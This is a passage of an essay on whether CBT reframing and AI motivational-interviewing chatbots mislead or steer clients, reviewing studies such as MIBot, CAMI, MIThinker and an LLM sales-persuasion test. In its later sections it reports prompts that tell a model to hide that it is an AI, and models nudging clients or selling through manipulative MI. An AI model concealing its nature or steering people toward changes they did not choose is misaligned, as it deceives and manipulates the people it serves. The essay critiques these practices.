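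Moorey, who practises CBT in London, sorts restructuring techniques by the standard they apply to a thought. A therapist can ask "What is the evidence?" to test whether the thought is true, or "What is the effect of believing it?" to test whether it is useful. Asking "What would you say to a friend?" invites the client to look at the situation from another perspective, without testing the thought for truth or usefulness.

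These standards can conflict. A tightrope walker who thinks "If I fall I will die" is right, but the thought won't help her across, an example Moorey got from Beck. A man with multiple sclerosis may get up every morning because he hopes for a cure in his lifetime, though that hope may be unrealistic. Moorey would ask whether the hope was helping the man rather than set out to correct it. He might bring it up if the man spent so much time researching cures that his family suffered.

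Judging a thought by its usefulness is not deceptive if the client knows that this is the standard. The tightrope walker can stop dwelling on the drop without coming to believe that it is harmless. The problem arises when a client thinks she is finding out what is true while the therapist is helping her find something she can live with. She is then mistaken about why she believes her new thought, and on the trickery account she has a complaint even if the thought is right. Moorey says that people are more likely to change their thinking if they and the therapist agree on the standard. Agreement also protects the client from being misled.

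The philosopher Sahanika Ratnayake thinks that CBT as a whole aims to be useful. *The epistemic relevance of cognitive behavioural therapy* (Bamboulis and Bortolotti, 2022) sets out her argument before replying to it. On her view, CBT gives people a more positive interpretation of the facts, which protects them from anxiety and depression, but it doesn't make their judgements of themselves more accurate or their predictions more reliable. She accepts that the new interpretation is an improvement, but not in their knowledge.

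Bamboulis and Bortolotti discuss Ratnayake's example of a student who does poorly on a test and concludes that she will fail the whole course. Therapy might prompt her to consider that this was the hardest test of the course, that she was tired, or that the test covered material nobody had taught yet. She is then no longer certain that she will fail. Bamboulis and Bortolotti count this as progress toward knowledge even if she does fail, because she now compares her first thought with alternatives instead of simply accepting it.

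This is right, since people can reach a true belief carelessly. But all three of Susie's new explanations are comforting, and nobody considers that the later tests might be harder. The best defence of the example is the one available to Ruth's counsellor, that a conversation that favours comforting explanations can correct for a week spent on gloomy ones. Susie had presumably considered the gloomy explanations already, but a therapist who relies on that defence still has to find out whether she had.

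Their other reply is less useful for defending restructuring against the charge of manipulation. They argue that mildly inflated beliefs, such as overestimating one's own talents, keep people going after a setback and so help them achieve things, including a better understanding of the world. That may be true, but a therapist could hardly tell Susie "this is an illusion, and it will do you good," because the benefit would depend on her not knowing how the method worked. Their point about self-fulfilling predictions is stronger. Susie is more likely to pass if she thinks she can, because she will study, so her hopeful belief can help make itself true.

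### Is distressed thinking distorted?

In The Conversation's *CBT is wrong in how it understands mental illness*, Ratnayake doubts that distressed people reliably think less accurately than everyone else. If they don't, restructuring is harder to defend as a search for truth. Healthy people also jump to conclusions and overgeneralise, and the questionnaires meant to detect distorted thinking often measure something else. The item "I'm so disappointed in myself" expresses a feeling. "I do few things as well as others" might be true, and checking it would take data about other people. Another item, that a good person must help everyone who needs it, raises a moral question.

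She also cites *depressive realism*, the hypothesis that depressed people see some things more accurately. It comes from an experiment that the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes how students chose on each trial whether to press a button, which had no effect on whether a light came on. Students who weren't depressed thought they had some control over the light, while mildly depressed students were better at noticing that they had none.

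Other researchers have found the same thing. In *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, volunteers with few symptoms of depression rated their control at 14.90 on average, and those with more symptoms at 1.16, when the correct answer was zero. The result was barely statistically significant (p = .047). But *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a forum review of the research, describes an experiment in which the pattern reversed when somebody was watching, and the depressed students were the overconfident ones.

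Michael Moore and David Fresco combined 75 studies with 7,305 participants in *Depressive realism* (2012). They found that depressed people were slightly less biased than non-depressed people, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.07. If one person were picked at random from each group, the depressed person would be the less biased of the two only about 52 percent of the time. The effect was 0.15 in studies that had no objective standard to check answers against, but it nearly disappeared, at 0.03, in studies that had one.

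In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) tried the control task again with 246 online workers and 134 students and found no sign of depressive realism in either group. Online workers with more symptoms overestimated their control, while depression predicted no particular bias among the students, according to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*. InsideHook also notes that it is debatable how directly the study replicated the original. Moore said the results had undermined his own belief in the effect, HealthDay reported.

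Even the original result may not show that depressed people reason better. *Illusions of causality* offers another explanation, that depressed people are more passive and so press the button less. Someone who presses on nearly every trial rarely sees the light come on by itself, so pressing less often makes it easier to learn that the button does nothing. Outside the laboratory, the same passivity could leave a person worse informed. A man who never phones anyone because he believes that nobody wants to hear from him won't collect much evidence against that belief. Moorey suggests that such a client ring a friend and propose a drink, which tests the belief better than an hour of discussing it.

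So depressive realism gives Ratnayake little support, though her criticism of the questionnaires doesn't depend on it. Its failure doesn't help her opponents much either. In Moore and Fresco's analysis, both groups were too positive on average, but the depressed participants were less so (*d* = 0.14) than the others (*d* = 0.29). Many of the tasks were artificial, and Bamboulis and Bortolotti say that any advantage in accuracy doesn't extend to major depression. But a therapist still can't infer that a client's gloomy thought is false from the fact that the client is depressed, and has to examine the thought itself.

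### Is it the questioning that helps?

If restructuring works by helping people reason, clients should improve more when therapists question them well. Padesky says nobody had studied this in 1993, and there still isn't much research. She cites a 2015 study of depressed clients in which more Socratic questioning predicted greater improvement by the next session, even after allowing for how well clients got on with their therapists. In a 2017 study of treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, clients improved more when their therapists were more skilled at Socratic questioning. James Overholser and Eleanor Beale reviewed the field in *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023) and found no research on whether Socratic questioning leaves patients better off at the end of therapy.

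These studies can't rule out that clients who are already improving are easier to question well. A 2018 experiment controlled the therapist's behavior more tightly but measured less. Members of the public watched a ten-minute video in which a therapist either told a client about panic disorder or drew the same information out of the client with questions. Viewers thought the questioning was more helpful and the therapist more empathetic. This supports asking questions, but it also calls for caution, because people may like a therapist's questions without being any better at judging the conclusions they lead to.

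Moorey reports a 2021 analysis of 45 depression studies that compared restructuring with behavioural activation, in which clients plan and do more activities without necessarily examining their thoughts. Both worked better than usual care, and neither worked better than the other. People also often improve before their thinking changes. Joan's rating might fall because she is sleeping better for reasons unrelated to the worksheet. A therapist therefore can't point to a client's recovery as evidence that her new thoughts are true, though none of this makes restructuring a poor treatment.

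### Two thoughts, four reframes

The difference between accuracy and comfort is easier to see in an example. Callum, an invented student, thinks "I failed one exam, so I am a failure." He got 34 in statistics, where the pass mark was 40, after doing four of the ten problem sheets. He has passed his nine other exams and can resit statistics in August.

Denise, also invented, is Black and thinks, "My manager passes me over because of my race." In four years her manager has promoted three white colleagues ahead of her, two of them less experienced, and given her a different reason each time.

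The numbers below are invented too. They measure, from 0 to 100, how strongly each person believes the original thought and how upset they are, before and after hearing the reframe.

| | Reframe | Belief | Distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callum, accuracy | "I failed statistics after skipping most of the work. I've passed everything else, and I can pass this if I do the sheets." | 90 → 30 | 80 → 45 |
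| Callum, comfort | "It was a badly written exam, and I'll sail through the resit." | 90 → 20 | 80 → 25 |
| Denise, accuracy | "Race is a likely explanation, though I can't prove it yet. I can ask how he compared us." | 85 → 85 | 80 → 65 |
| Denise, comfort | "He probably hasn't noticed how much I do." | 85 → 40 | 80 → 40 |

The comforting reframe scores better on both belief in the original thought and distress. A fall in belief means that the client has changed her mind, and a fall in distress means that she feels better, but neither rating depends on whether her original thought was true.

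### "I failed one exam, so I am a failure"

Callum's thought contains both an inference and a judgment of himself. He generalizes from one exam to everything else, and his nine passes show that this inference is bad. The judgment that he is a failure is harder to check, because exam results can't settle what makes a person a failure. An accurate reframe can correct only the inference, and has to leave Callum to decide how much exams matter to him.

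The therapist's suggestion easily passes the test questions. Callum can see what she is asking him to consider, and it gives him something to weigh. It leaves him with no false belief, and he can freely reject it. She also cares about his reasons, since she would have written something else if he had failed nine exams and passed one. He will probably still agree with the suggestion in August.

The comforting version suggests that the examiner was at fault, although Callum's own account points to the problem sheets. If the therapist knows this and offers the reframe anyway, she is inducing a false belief, which is trickery on Noggle's account. If she would say the same to any student with a bad mark, she also meets Klenk's test of indifference. The benefit of optimism doesn't justify the reframe either. Believing that he can pass may get Callum to work, but blaming a badly written exam gives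 him no reason to open the sheets. He would have some reason to resent this reframe when he took the resit.

A friend could say the same thing to Callum in the pub and do little wrong, because Callum would take it as kindness and discount it. He won't discount it in the same way if a therapist says it at the end of an exercise about evidence.

### "My manager passes me over because of my race"

Denise's thought may be true. How strongly her evidence supports it depends on how many of the staff eligible for promotion are Black, a number she might not put on a worksheet.

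If half of the eligible staff were Black and race made no difference, three promotions in a row would all go to white staff one time in eight. If the manager never promoted Black staff, it would happen every time. Someone who started out thinking these two explanations equally likely should now be about 89 percent confident of discrimination. But if only one in ten of the eligible staff were Black, all three promotions would go to white staff 73 percent of the time without discrimination, and the same person should be only about 58 percent confident. The manager's changing reasons might raise both confidence figures, and this calculation leaves out everything else Denise knows about him.

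A careful therapist would therefore ask about the other candidates before suggesting any reframe. The answer could leave Denise's belief at 85 or raise it to 95, and the exercise would have worked either way. The accurate reframe in the table helps her a little because it gives her something to do and doesn't require her to doubt what she has seen.

The comforting reframe gives the manager an innocent motive that nothing in Denise's description supports. It may also harm her, since she would probably respond by working longer hours to get noticed. It could be hard to refuse as well, because CBT has names for errors in reasoning, such as jumping to conclusions, and a client who insists that her manager is discriminating against her may be told she is making one. That penalizes disagreement, which is a sign of manipulation on the pressure account.

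A therapist could also comfort Denise by agreeing at once that the manager was racist, but this would skip the evidence just as completely. If she then accused him publicly and there turned out to be a good explanation, she would face the consequences.

### The comparison with gaslighting

Some patients think reframing a real grievance is a form of gaslighting. In a patient-forum thread about Ratnayake's article *CBT is wrong in how it understands mental illness*, a commenter applies the word to therapists who tell people with chronic illness that their beliefs are faulty, and says this would be wrong even if the patients felt better. One comment shows only that people make the complaint. Ratnayake makes it more carefully, using the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of *epistemic injustice*. On this view, a therapist wrongs a client by treating what she says as unreliable because she belongs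 to a group whose word people already tend to discount, in this case the mentally ill. Denise might be wronged in this way twice over.

"Gaslighting" is too strong a word for most cases. A gaslighter usually wants the other person to doubt her own judgement, whereas most therapists want the client to use it. Asking Denise what else might explain the promotions doesn't undermine her, and a good lawyer would ask her the same thing. But therapy could damage her confidence whatever the therapist's motives. If she brings six complaints about work over six months and each time leaves with a kinder view of her manager, she may learn that she can't trust what she notices. On the relational view of autonomy, she would have lost something she needs to judge the seventh complaint. A therapist could check for this by looking back over the record for a thought that still seemed accurate after they had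 examined it.

Defenders of CBT reply that when a client's thoughts are true, good therapists help the client deal with the situation instead of disputing the thoughts. Moorey recommends this for people facing real adversity, who often object that their thoughts "aren't distorted they are real". He would ask them how they have coped before, what they can still control and what matters most to them. Jahan Ara, a therapist in Pakistan interviewed in The Swaddle's *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Was a Therapy Mainstay*, also thinks CBT can respect clients' valid concerns, provided the therapist recognises social problems. But she says many therapists see the issue as lying within the individual.

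It is a good reply, and for Denise it leads to useful advice. She could write down dates and what her manager said, ask for the promotion criteria, and talk to a union representative or a lawyer. But this advice comes up only if the therapist first takes seriously that the thought might be true, and Ara's remark suggests that some therapists never do. Ratnayake makes a wider criticism in *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy and the Pathologization and Medicalization of Ordinary Experiences*, arguing that CBT's understanding of mental illness contributes to treating ordinary experiences as disorders. That criticism could also apply to how therapists treat anger at being passed over unfairly, which is an ordinary experience.

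Judging a thought by its usefulness instead of its truth doesn't remove the difficulty either, because a thought can be useful for one purpose and not for another. Denise's belief that her manager discriminates against her may keep her awake, but it may also get her to a lawyer before it is too late to bring a claim. If "unhelpful" means only "upsetting", a therapist could talk her out of a belief she needs.

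### Reframes written by a language model

Software can now write reframes as well as provide worksheets. Ashish Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*, collected 600 examples of situations, thoughts and reframes from mental health practitioners and used them to guide a language model. They scored reframes on seven features, including positivity, empathy and rationality. When they tested the system on a mental health website, the more than 2,000 participants preferred very empathetic or specific reframes over very positive ones.

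This suggests that people don't just want cheering up, which is mildly reassuring. But specific reframes aren't always accurate. "He hasn't noticed how much you did on the Leeds contract" is more specific than Denise's comforting reframe but has no more evidence behind it. A rationality score doesn't solve this problem, because a reframe can be well reasoned and still rest on a wrong guess about her manager.

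In 2024, Sharma and colleagues published a larger field study with over 15,000 participants. The program led people through the steps of restructuring and suggested reframes for them to choose from. The researchers reported that it reduced the intensity of negative emotion for 67 percent of participants and helped 65 percent overcome their negative thoughts. These figures measure relief, not how many of the thoughts were false. The researchers would have had trouble finding that out, since they knew only what people had typed about their lives.

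The models in both studies are well behind those in use at the end of 2026. A newer one would probably write a more convincing reframe for Denise, which makes the choice of measure more important. If a company keeps whichever reframes reduce users' distress fastest, it will tend to keep sentences like the comforting ones in the table, without anyone deciding to mislead Callum or Denise.

Letting users choose the reframe helps protect them from pressure, but they choose from what the model offers. If the program suggests to Denise that her manager is busy, that he hasn't noticed her work, or that her turn will come, she can choose freely and still not find the most likely explanation. The program could do better by asking her who else was eligible before suggesting anything, and by including an option that leaves her belief unchanged.

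## How AI counsellors are built to evoke change, and what tests of them found

The simplest way to get a language model to do motivational interviewing (MI) is to ask for it in the *prompt*, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. Most models have been trained on enough text about MI to make an attempt. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Mahmood, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes starting this way with MIBot, a chatbot for smokers that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its first prompt, three lines long, told the model to act as a skilled MI counsellor and help smokers resolve their ambivalence, and gave the client's name.

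The engineers and clinicians on the project then read practice conversations, met every two weeks, and added instructions to fix problems. MIBot talked too much, so they told it not to talk more than the client. It also brought up smoking too soon, so they had it begin with small talk. With the final prompt, it asks permission before giving advice and leaves planning until the client uses more change talk and less sustain talk. This guards against the premature planning that Miller and Rollnick blamed for the failed trial with drug users.

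Another copy of GPT-4o, the moderator, checks each reply before the smoker sees it and can have it rewritten up to five times. It flags replies that encourage self-harm or "evoke sustain talk", meaning that they directly encourage the client to carry on smoking. It allows neutral reflections of what the client likes about cigarettes. Few people would object to this filter in a program for smokers. But if an operator copied it into an app that promotes exercise classes, the app could never tell Ruth "Perhaps staying at home suits you better", even if that were true.

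### Choosing what to say next

Models given only a simple prompt tend to ask too many questions. In one set of simulated sessions, GPT-4o asked between three and four questions for every reflection, whereas human counsellors in good demonstrations of MI reflected more often than they asked. Researchers have therefore broken the counsellor's job into steps and had the model do them one at a time.

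In *CAMI*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025) built a counsellor that works this way. It needs the problem behaviour specified in advance. If Joan were the client, it would go through four steps before each reply.

1. **Infer her state.** CAMI uses a theory that divides change into stages. In *precontemplation* a person isn't seriously considering a change, in *contemplation*, she is weighing it up, and in *preparation* she has committed herself to it. Joan is probably in contemplation. CAMI's stated goal is to get clients to preparation.

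2. **Look for a topic that motivates her.** Early in the conversation, CAMI raises five broad areas (health, money, relationships, law and education) and estimates how likely each is to evoke change talk. It settles on one when its estimate passes 40 percent, or after six turns. It can then move to a narrower topic, try a neighbouring one or go back up. There are 59 specific topics at the bottom of this tree.

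3. **Choose a strategy.** It picks one or two MI skills, such as an open question or a complex reflection.

4. **Write and select a reply.** If it has picked two skills, it drafts a reply using each one and another using both, then keeps the draft that fits the conversation best.

Joan might shrug when CAMI mentions her liver and become talkative when it mentions her family. CAMI would then explore family topics until it reached her daughter. A good human counsellor would do much the same, and this could help Joan see why she wants to drink less. But CAMI judges topics by whether they evoke change talk, and Joan could produce change talk about her sister out of politeness. A program that keeps trying topics until one gets a response is more likely to use such a polite remark to sway her, unless it also asks how much the topic matters to her.

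*Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (Zeng and Nakano, 2025) describes a system that writes structured notes during the conversation, filing what the client says under goals, problems, experiences and plans. It uses examples from real MI sessions to decide which notes to respond to and what to ask about next. The notes on a problem have places for the harm it does and the need to improve it. They have no obvious place for what Joan likes about wine, though it could go in a general description.

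Zeng and Nakano wanted to reduce people's reliance on AI advice, because earlier research had found that AI counsellors lectured users and imposed solutions on them. They tested the system with 192 participants and report that it followed MI principles in its replies and often asked for change talk. The system might do more for users' independence if they could read its notes. Joan could then see which of her remarks it had kept and add what was missing, as she can with a thought record.

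### Training on a counsellor's reasoning

Unlike a prompt, *training* changes the model itself, making it more likely to produce some kinds of output than others. In one method, *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts, a formula gives each a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. An AI counsellor trained this way will learn to do whatever the reward measures, so it matters whether the reward includes change talk.

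In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write the private thoughts of an MI counsellor, which a larger model uses to write the reply. Real counsellors don't usually write down their thoughts, so the researchers reconstructed them from 110 good demonstration sessions. They gave a language model each of the counsellor's replies and the conversation before it, and had it infer thoughts that could have led to the reply. This produced about 31,000 thoughts, because the same reply can have many explanations.

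Each thought covers the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust in the counsellor, and ends by choosing a strategy. The model first learned to imitate these thoughts, then went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

*R* = *R*(format) + *R*(alignment) + *R*(reasonableness)

The format reward is 1 if the thought has all the required parts and 0 if it doesn't. The alignment reward is the share of six items (five judgements about the client, plus the strategy) that match the reconstructed thought. A separate model, trained on people's preferences about reasoning in general, scores reasonableness between 0 and 1. So a complete thought that matches on three of the six items and scores 0.8 for reasonableness earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 out of 3.

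The reward doesn't include a count of change talk or a rating of how well the conversation follows MI. The researchers used such ratings only afterwards, to test the result. MIThinker therefore isn't rewarded directly for steering people. It learns to steer from examples of counsellors doing so skilfully, and its reward is higher when its judgements match those the counsellors supposedly made.

In one of those examples, a man whose workplace has banned smoking tells the counsellor that he isn't going to quit and asks for something to help him get through the day. The reconstructed thought correctly describes him as seeing no need to quit and defending his habit. It then includes a plan to ask how ready he is to quit, to build "momentum for potential change". This doesn't address his practical question, which a pharmacist could have answered by telling him about nicotine gum.

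The prompt for the model that writes the replies makes this kind of mistake likely. It describes a session "aimed at changing client's behavior", followed by a blank where someone enters the behaviour before the client has said anything. In MI, that decision is part of the focusing task. The prompt also forbids the model to mention MI or reveal that it is an AI, on the grounds that this would "break their heart". That was harmless here because the clients were simulated, but an operator who reused the prompt would be hiding from real people both the method and the fact that their counsellor is an AI.

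Experts who compared different models' reasoning also noticed the directiveness. In one case, they preferred a general-purpose model's reasoning because MIThinker's seemed too focused on moving the client to the preparation stage. The general-purpose model's reasoning included a reminder not to push too hard.

### What the MITI scales reward

Researchers usually judge AI counsellors with MITI, a coding system designed for rating human counsellors. Raters give each session four scores from 1 to 5. Two of these, partnership and empathy, concern the relationship, and the other two concern the client's talk about change. Yang and colleagues explain what the scores mean.

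| Scale | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | The counsellor gives no explicit attention or preference to what the client says in favour of change. | The counsellor works hard throughout to make the client's talk in favour of change deeper, stronger or more sustained. |
| Softening sustain talk | The counsellor keeps responding in ways that bring out more, or deeper, arguments for staying the same. | The counsellor works hard throughout to make the client's talk in favour of staying the same weaker, shallower or less sustained. |

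The average of these two scores is the session's *technical* score, and the average of partnership and empathy is its *relational* score.

Ruth has three reasons for joining the exercise class and three against. One counsellor dwells on her blood pressure, her wish for company and her grandchildren, and moves on quickly whenever she mentions her husband or the fee. This counsellor might get 5 on both scales in the table, for a technical score of 5. Another counsellor, who gives all six reasons equal time, would probably get about 3 on each. If both were equally warm and collaborative, their relational scores would be the same, and the first would be rated the better counsellor.

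If we now learned that Ruth's knee was badly damaged and the class would make it worse, neither technical score would change. Raters score how the counsellor responds to Ruth's remarks, and the scale doesn't measure whether the change would be good for her.

MI is supposed to favour one side, so a scale like MITI, which measures how well a trainee does MI, should detect this. A supervisor can decide separately whether the trainee should have used MI with Ruth at all. When a developer uses MITI as a training target or to choose between models, there may be nobody to make that decision. If two models are equally skilled in other respects, the one that steers more consistently scores higher, whether it is talking to Joan about wine or to Ruth about an exercise class.

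*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that lists more change talk and less sustain talk among the signs of success, along with equality, empathy and use of the MI skills. The prompt tells the model to be "selective in summarising, to highlight change talk". It also warns against leaving out the other side, but the stated danger is that the model might "sound insincere".

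That is a poor reason for including a client's objections. A counsellor who mentions Ruth's sore knee to sound sincere will mention just enough of her case against the class to keep her trust, rather than as much as she needs to decide well. The prompt does require that the model's "skills and tricks" serve the client's benefit, which is MI's principle of compassion, but the benchmark measures the skills without measuring whether the client benefits.

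### Simulated clients who ought to change

Developers can't try every version of a counsellor on real patients, so they often have it talk to another language model that plays the client. The tests of CAMI and MIThinker both used this method, with five conversations for each of 38 client profiles taken from demonstration sessions, or 190 per counsellor. A conversation counted as a success if the counsellor got the client motivated to change.

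With GPT-4o writing the replies, the extra steps raised the success rate from about 32 percent of conversations with a simple prompt to 47 percent in the system using MIThinker and 53 percent in CAMI. But CAMI took about 33 seconds per reply, which is too slow for a real conversation, while the MIThinker system took about five.

The choice of profiles makes these results hard to interpret. For CAMI, the researchers selected sessions that human counsellors had conducted successfully, so every simulated client was modelled on someone who had been ready to change. None was like Ruth, who could reasonably go either way, and none was a patient who had thought carefully about a treatment and refused it. A program that pushed everybody toward change as effectively as possible would get the highest score on such a test, because the test included nobody it should have left alone.

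Developers could fix this without much expense. They could give half the simulated clients good reasons not to change, which those clients would reveal only if the counsellor asked. Talking one of these clients into changing would count as a failure. If a counsellor persuaded 60 percent of the other clients to change but only 5 percent of these, it would be telling the two groups apart, whereas persuading 60 percent of both would show only that it was persuasive.

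Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the MIThinker sessions on the MITI scales, and describe the scores as comparable to those of human counsellors in good sessions. But on cultivating change talk, the system scored 3.14 when GPT-4o wrote its replies, well below the 3.95 for good human sessions. It was still closer to that score than to the 2.03 for poor sessions.

### Comparing models with a psychiatrist

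Jha and colleagues used transcripts instead of simulated clients. They took 34 recorded sessions in which a psychiatrist at an addiction clinic in Bengaluru had used MI with real patients, mostly about alcohol or opioids. At each point where the psychiatrist spoke, they had a language model generate an alternative reply, leaving the patient's words unchanged. They did the same with 96 shorter transcripts they had written or adapted, for which the psychiatrist had as much time as she liked to improve the counsellor's lines.

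All ten models tested on the written transcripts reached at least a fair standard on the MITI's overall scores. The three best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Gemma 3, were then tested on the real sessions. Newer models have since replaced them, so current systems are more likely to score higher than lower on the same test.

The researchers ranked each counsellor by its average place on five measures: technical score, relational score, the share of complex reflections, reflections per question, and brevity. Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 real sessions and the psychiatrist in seven. At least 96 percent of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39 percent of the psychiatrist's.

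It isn't clear that this makes the models better counsellors. The psychiatrist typically used seven words at a time, Gemini 27, and the other two about 45. When a patient explained that his father drank spirits undiluted and "would just gulp" them, she said very little, while the models offered him an interpretation of his feelings. Jha and colleagues point out that a well-timed "yeah" earns no credit under the code, though it may be the more helpful reply. A patient who has to listen to 45 words every time he pauses also has to keep track of more of what the counsellor has chosen to focus on.

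The patients' words were fixed, so no reply could change what a patient said next, and the models did not have to keep the conversation on course. Live tests have had weaker results. Jha and colleagues cite one by Oster and her team, in which GPT-4o talked with actors for 45 minutes and got a technical score of 2.5 and a relational score of 2.7. Jha and colleagues suggest that their own much more detailed prompt may explain part of the difference.

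Two other psychiatrists tried to tell which of the written transcripts had a human counsellor. They were right 56 percent of the time. They knew that two-thirds of the counsellors were models, so they could have scored 67 percent by always guessing "AI". At least in writing, then, a client probably couldn't rely on clumsy wording to remind her that she was talking to software.

The detailed coding includes a category for remarks that emphasise the client's autonomy, such as "it's up to you". In the 100 transcripts used to check agreement between raters, such remarks appeared 8 times, compared with more than 1,400 questions and more than 1,000 complex reflections. Some of those transcripts were deliberately bad examples, but the rest were supposed to be good MI. A counsellor can do well on the benchmark while hardly ever telling clients that the choice is theirs.

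### Tests with smokers

Developers were building chatbots to motivate smokers to quit before language models could write a whole conversation. In a study published in 2024, He and colleagues tested two such chatbots with 229 smokers, one using an MI style and the other a confrontational style. Smokers rated the MI chatbot more highly, mainly because they found it a better experience. But they reported a stronger intention to quit after talking to either chatbot, and the researchers found no clear evidence that MI had motivated them more.

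This matters for MIBot because its test had no comparison group. Mahmood and colleagues paid 106 smokers to talk to MIBot for about twenty minutes. The smokers answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 10 before the conversation, right after it and a week later.

| Question | Before | After | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is it to stop smoking? | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| How confident are you that you would succeed? | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
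| How ready are you to start now? | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The researchers had chosen confidence as their main measure because earlier studies found that it predicts quitting. Confidence rose by 1.7 points over the week, too much to put down to chance, but the change in readiness could have been due to chance. About 60 percent of the smokers became more confident, 28 percent stayed the same and the rest lost confidence.

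Some of the rise might have happened anyway. The researchers selected these smokers from a group of 159 largely because their confidence was low, and people who give an unusually low answer once tend to give a more typical one the next time, even if nothing has changed. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that paid participants may also want to please. In the 2024 study, smokers became keener to quit even after a chatbot confronted them, so some of MIBot's effect might come from spending twenty minutes thinking about smoking, whatever the counselling style. The team plans a randomised trial against a simpler program, which would help to separate these explanations.

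MIBot was good at getting change talk. Of the remarks smokers made for or against quitting, 59 percent were change talk, compared with 53 percent in good demonstrations by human counsellors and 23 percent in poor ones. GPT-4o labelled the remarks, but its labels agreed fairly well with those of four human raters on a sample of ten conversations. The demonstrations also covered problems other than smoking, so the six-point lead over good counsellors may not mean much.

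A 2019 study by Olafsson, O'Leary and Bickmore, *Coerced Change-Talk with Conversational Agents Promotes Confidence in Behavior Change*, gives another reason to be careful with confidence as a measure. If people become more confident even when a program forces change talk on them, then a rise in confidence can't show that MIBot's smokers were persuaded by reasons they cared about. Their confidence may still help them, since people who think they can quit are more likely to try. But it could also be a false belief about how hard quitting will be, which researchers could check by tracking how many of them quit.

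### What nobody asked the clients

All of this evidence concerns whether AI counsellors can do MI and whether people move toward change afterwards. We can learn much less from it about whether those people felt free, felt manipulated or were later glad of the result.

MIBot's test came closest to asking about this. Participants rated MIBot on a ten-item empathy questionnaire that patients normally use for doctors and nurses. The items included how well it helped them to take control and how well it made a plan *with* them. MIBot got its lowest average on the planning item, perhaps because its prompt had told it to leave planning until late. It scored 42 out of 50 overall, while nurses in another study averaged 46. Asked for three words to describe it, 24 people chose "understanding", 22 "helpful", six "repetitive" and one "overbearing".

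These answers are mildly reassuring about pressure, because people who feel pushed by someone don't often describe that person as understanding. They are not evidence against hidden influence, since Nina would also have called Dev helpful before she heard the trains. The follow-up survey asked about readiness, attempts to quit and changes in smoking, but not whether the smokers thought the conversation had been fair or would want another like it if they knew how it worked.

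The other tests were even less able to find this out. Simulated clients can't regret anything, and the patients in Bengaluru never saw the models' replies. Zeng and Nakano had real users but judged their system by how well it followed MI and listened. A 2025 review by Karve and colleagues, summarised by Jha and colleagues, covered fifteen studies of AI systems delivering MI. All fifteen reported that the systems were practical and that users accepted them, but acceptance is weak evidence here for the same reason that Nina's gratitude was. Only six of the studies had checked whether the systems were doing MI properly.

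Researchers could answer part of the question with existing data. Mahmood and colleagues have released the MIBot transcripts. When either side seems ready to finish, MIBot sums up the conversation and asks whether the smoker wants to continue. Researchers could list every reason each smoker gave for and against quitting, then count how many of each kind appear in the summary. This would show how lopsided the summaries were and whether the smokers who got the most lopsided ones also changed the most, though it wouldn't show whether anyone was manipulated.

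### Asking a model to sell with MI

Miller and Rollnick's ban on using MI for sales is useful with software only if the software or its operator follows it. In *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople*, Kong and Moon (2025) tested whether language models would follow it by asking five of them to use MI to sell harmful and neutral products, then examining 150 responses. The models showed fair knowledge of MI, but they produced unethical responses and were bad at spotting unethical uses of MI. Kong and Moon then reduced both problems with a prompt that made the models consider the ethics of MI before answering.

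The neutral products better test whether a model can recognise a misuse of MI. A model might refuse to sell cigarettes by any method because they kill people, but if it refuses to use MI to sell a mattress, the method must be the reason.

The ethics prompt would help an operator who hadn't thought about the matter, but it would do little to stop one who wants the sales, because the operator writes the prompt and can leave the ethics out. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may refuse more often or be better at selling. Somebody needs to repeat the test before anyone relies on its results.

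MITI wouldn't detect the problem. If the target behaviour is buying a mattress, "I do wake up with a stiff back" is change talk and "I can't really afford it" is sustain talk. A chatbot that warmly drew out the first remark and passed over the second in every conversation could score 5 on all four scales.

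## Does it matter that the counsellor is a machine?

A person trained in MI could sell mattresses as warmly as that chatbot, so the example doesn't show that a machine counsellor raises problems a human one wouldn't. Critics have proposed several differences between software and people that might raise such problems, and they have been arguing about some of them since 1966.

### Colby and Weizenbaum

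In 1966 the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues announced a program that could conduct a therapeutic conversation. The same year, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, which many people regard as the first chatbot. *The Potential Harms of AI Psychotherapy* (Ranisch and Meier, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. ELIZA's best-known script imitated a Rogerian counsellor, who can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about the world. Weizenbaum later called the script a parody, but Colby was serious about computer therapy. He thought there would never be enough therapists, and imagined computers treating "several hundred patients an hour".

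Weizenbaum accepted that such programs were feasible but thought it immoral to use them even if they helped, because a computer shouldn't replace a person in work that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding and love". Colby called this "pseudo-moralizing" and replied that it would be immoral to give up the benefits.

Both positions reappear in a 2026 article on the potential harms of AI psychotherapy by Tekin and Delehanty, who apparently did not know the history. Like Colby, they begin with the shortage of therapists, and like Weizenbaum, they worry that users will become dependent. They also doubt that software can reflect on itself, but their main concern is that a lack of self-reflection might make it worse at therapy. Weizenbaum would have rejected even a chatbot that formed a good working relationship with its patients, but Ranisch and Meier infer that Tekin and Delehanty would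 accept one.

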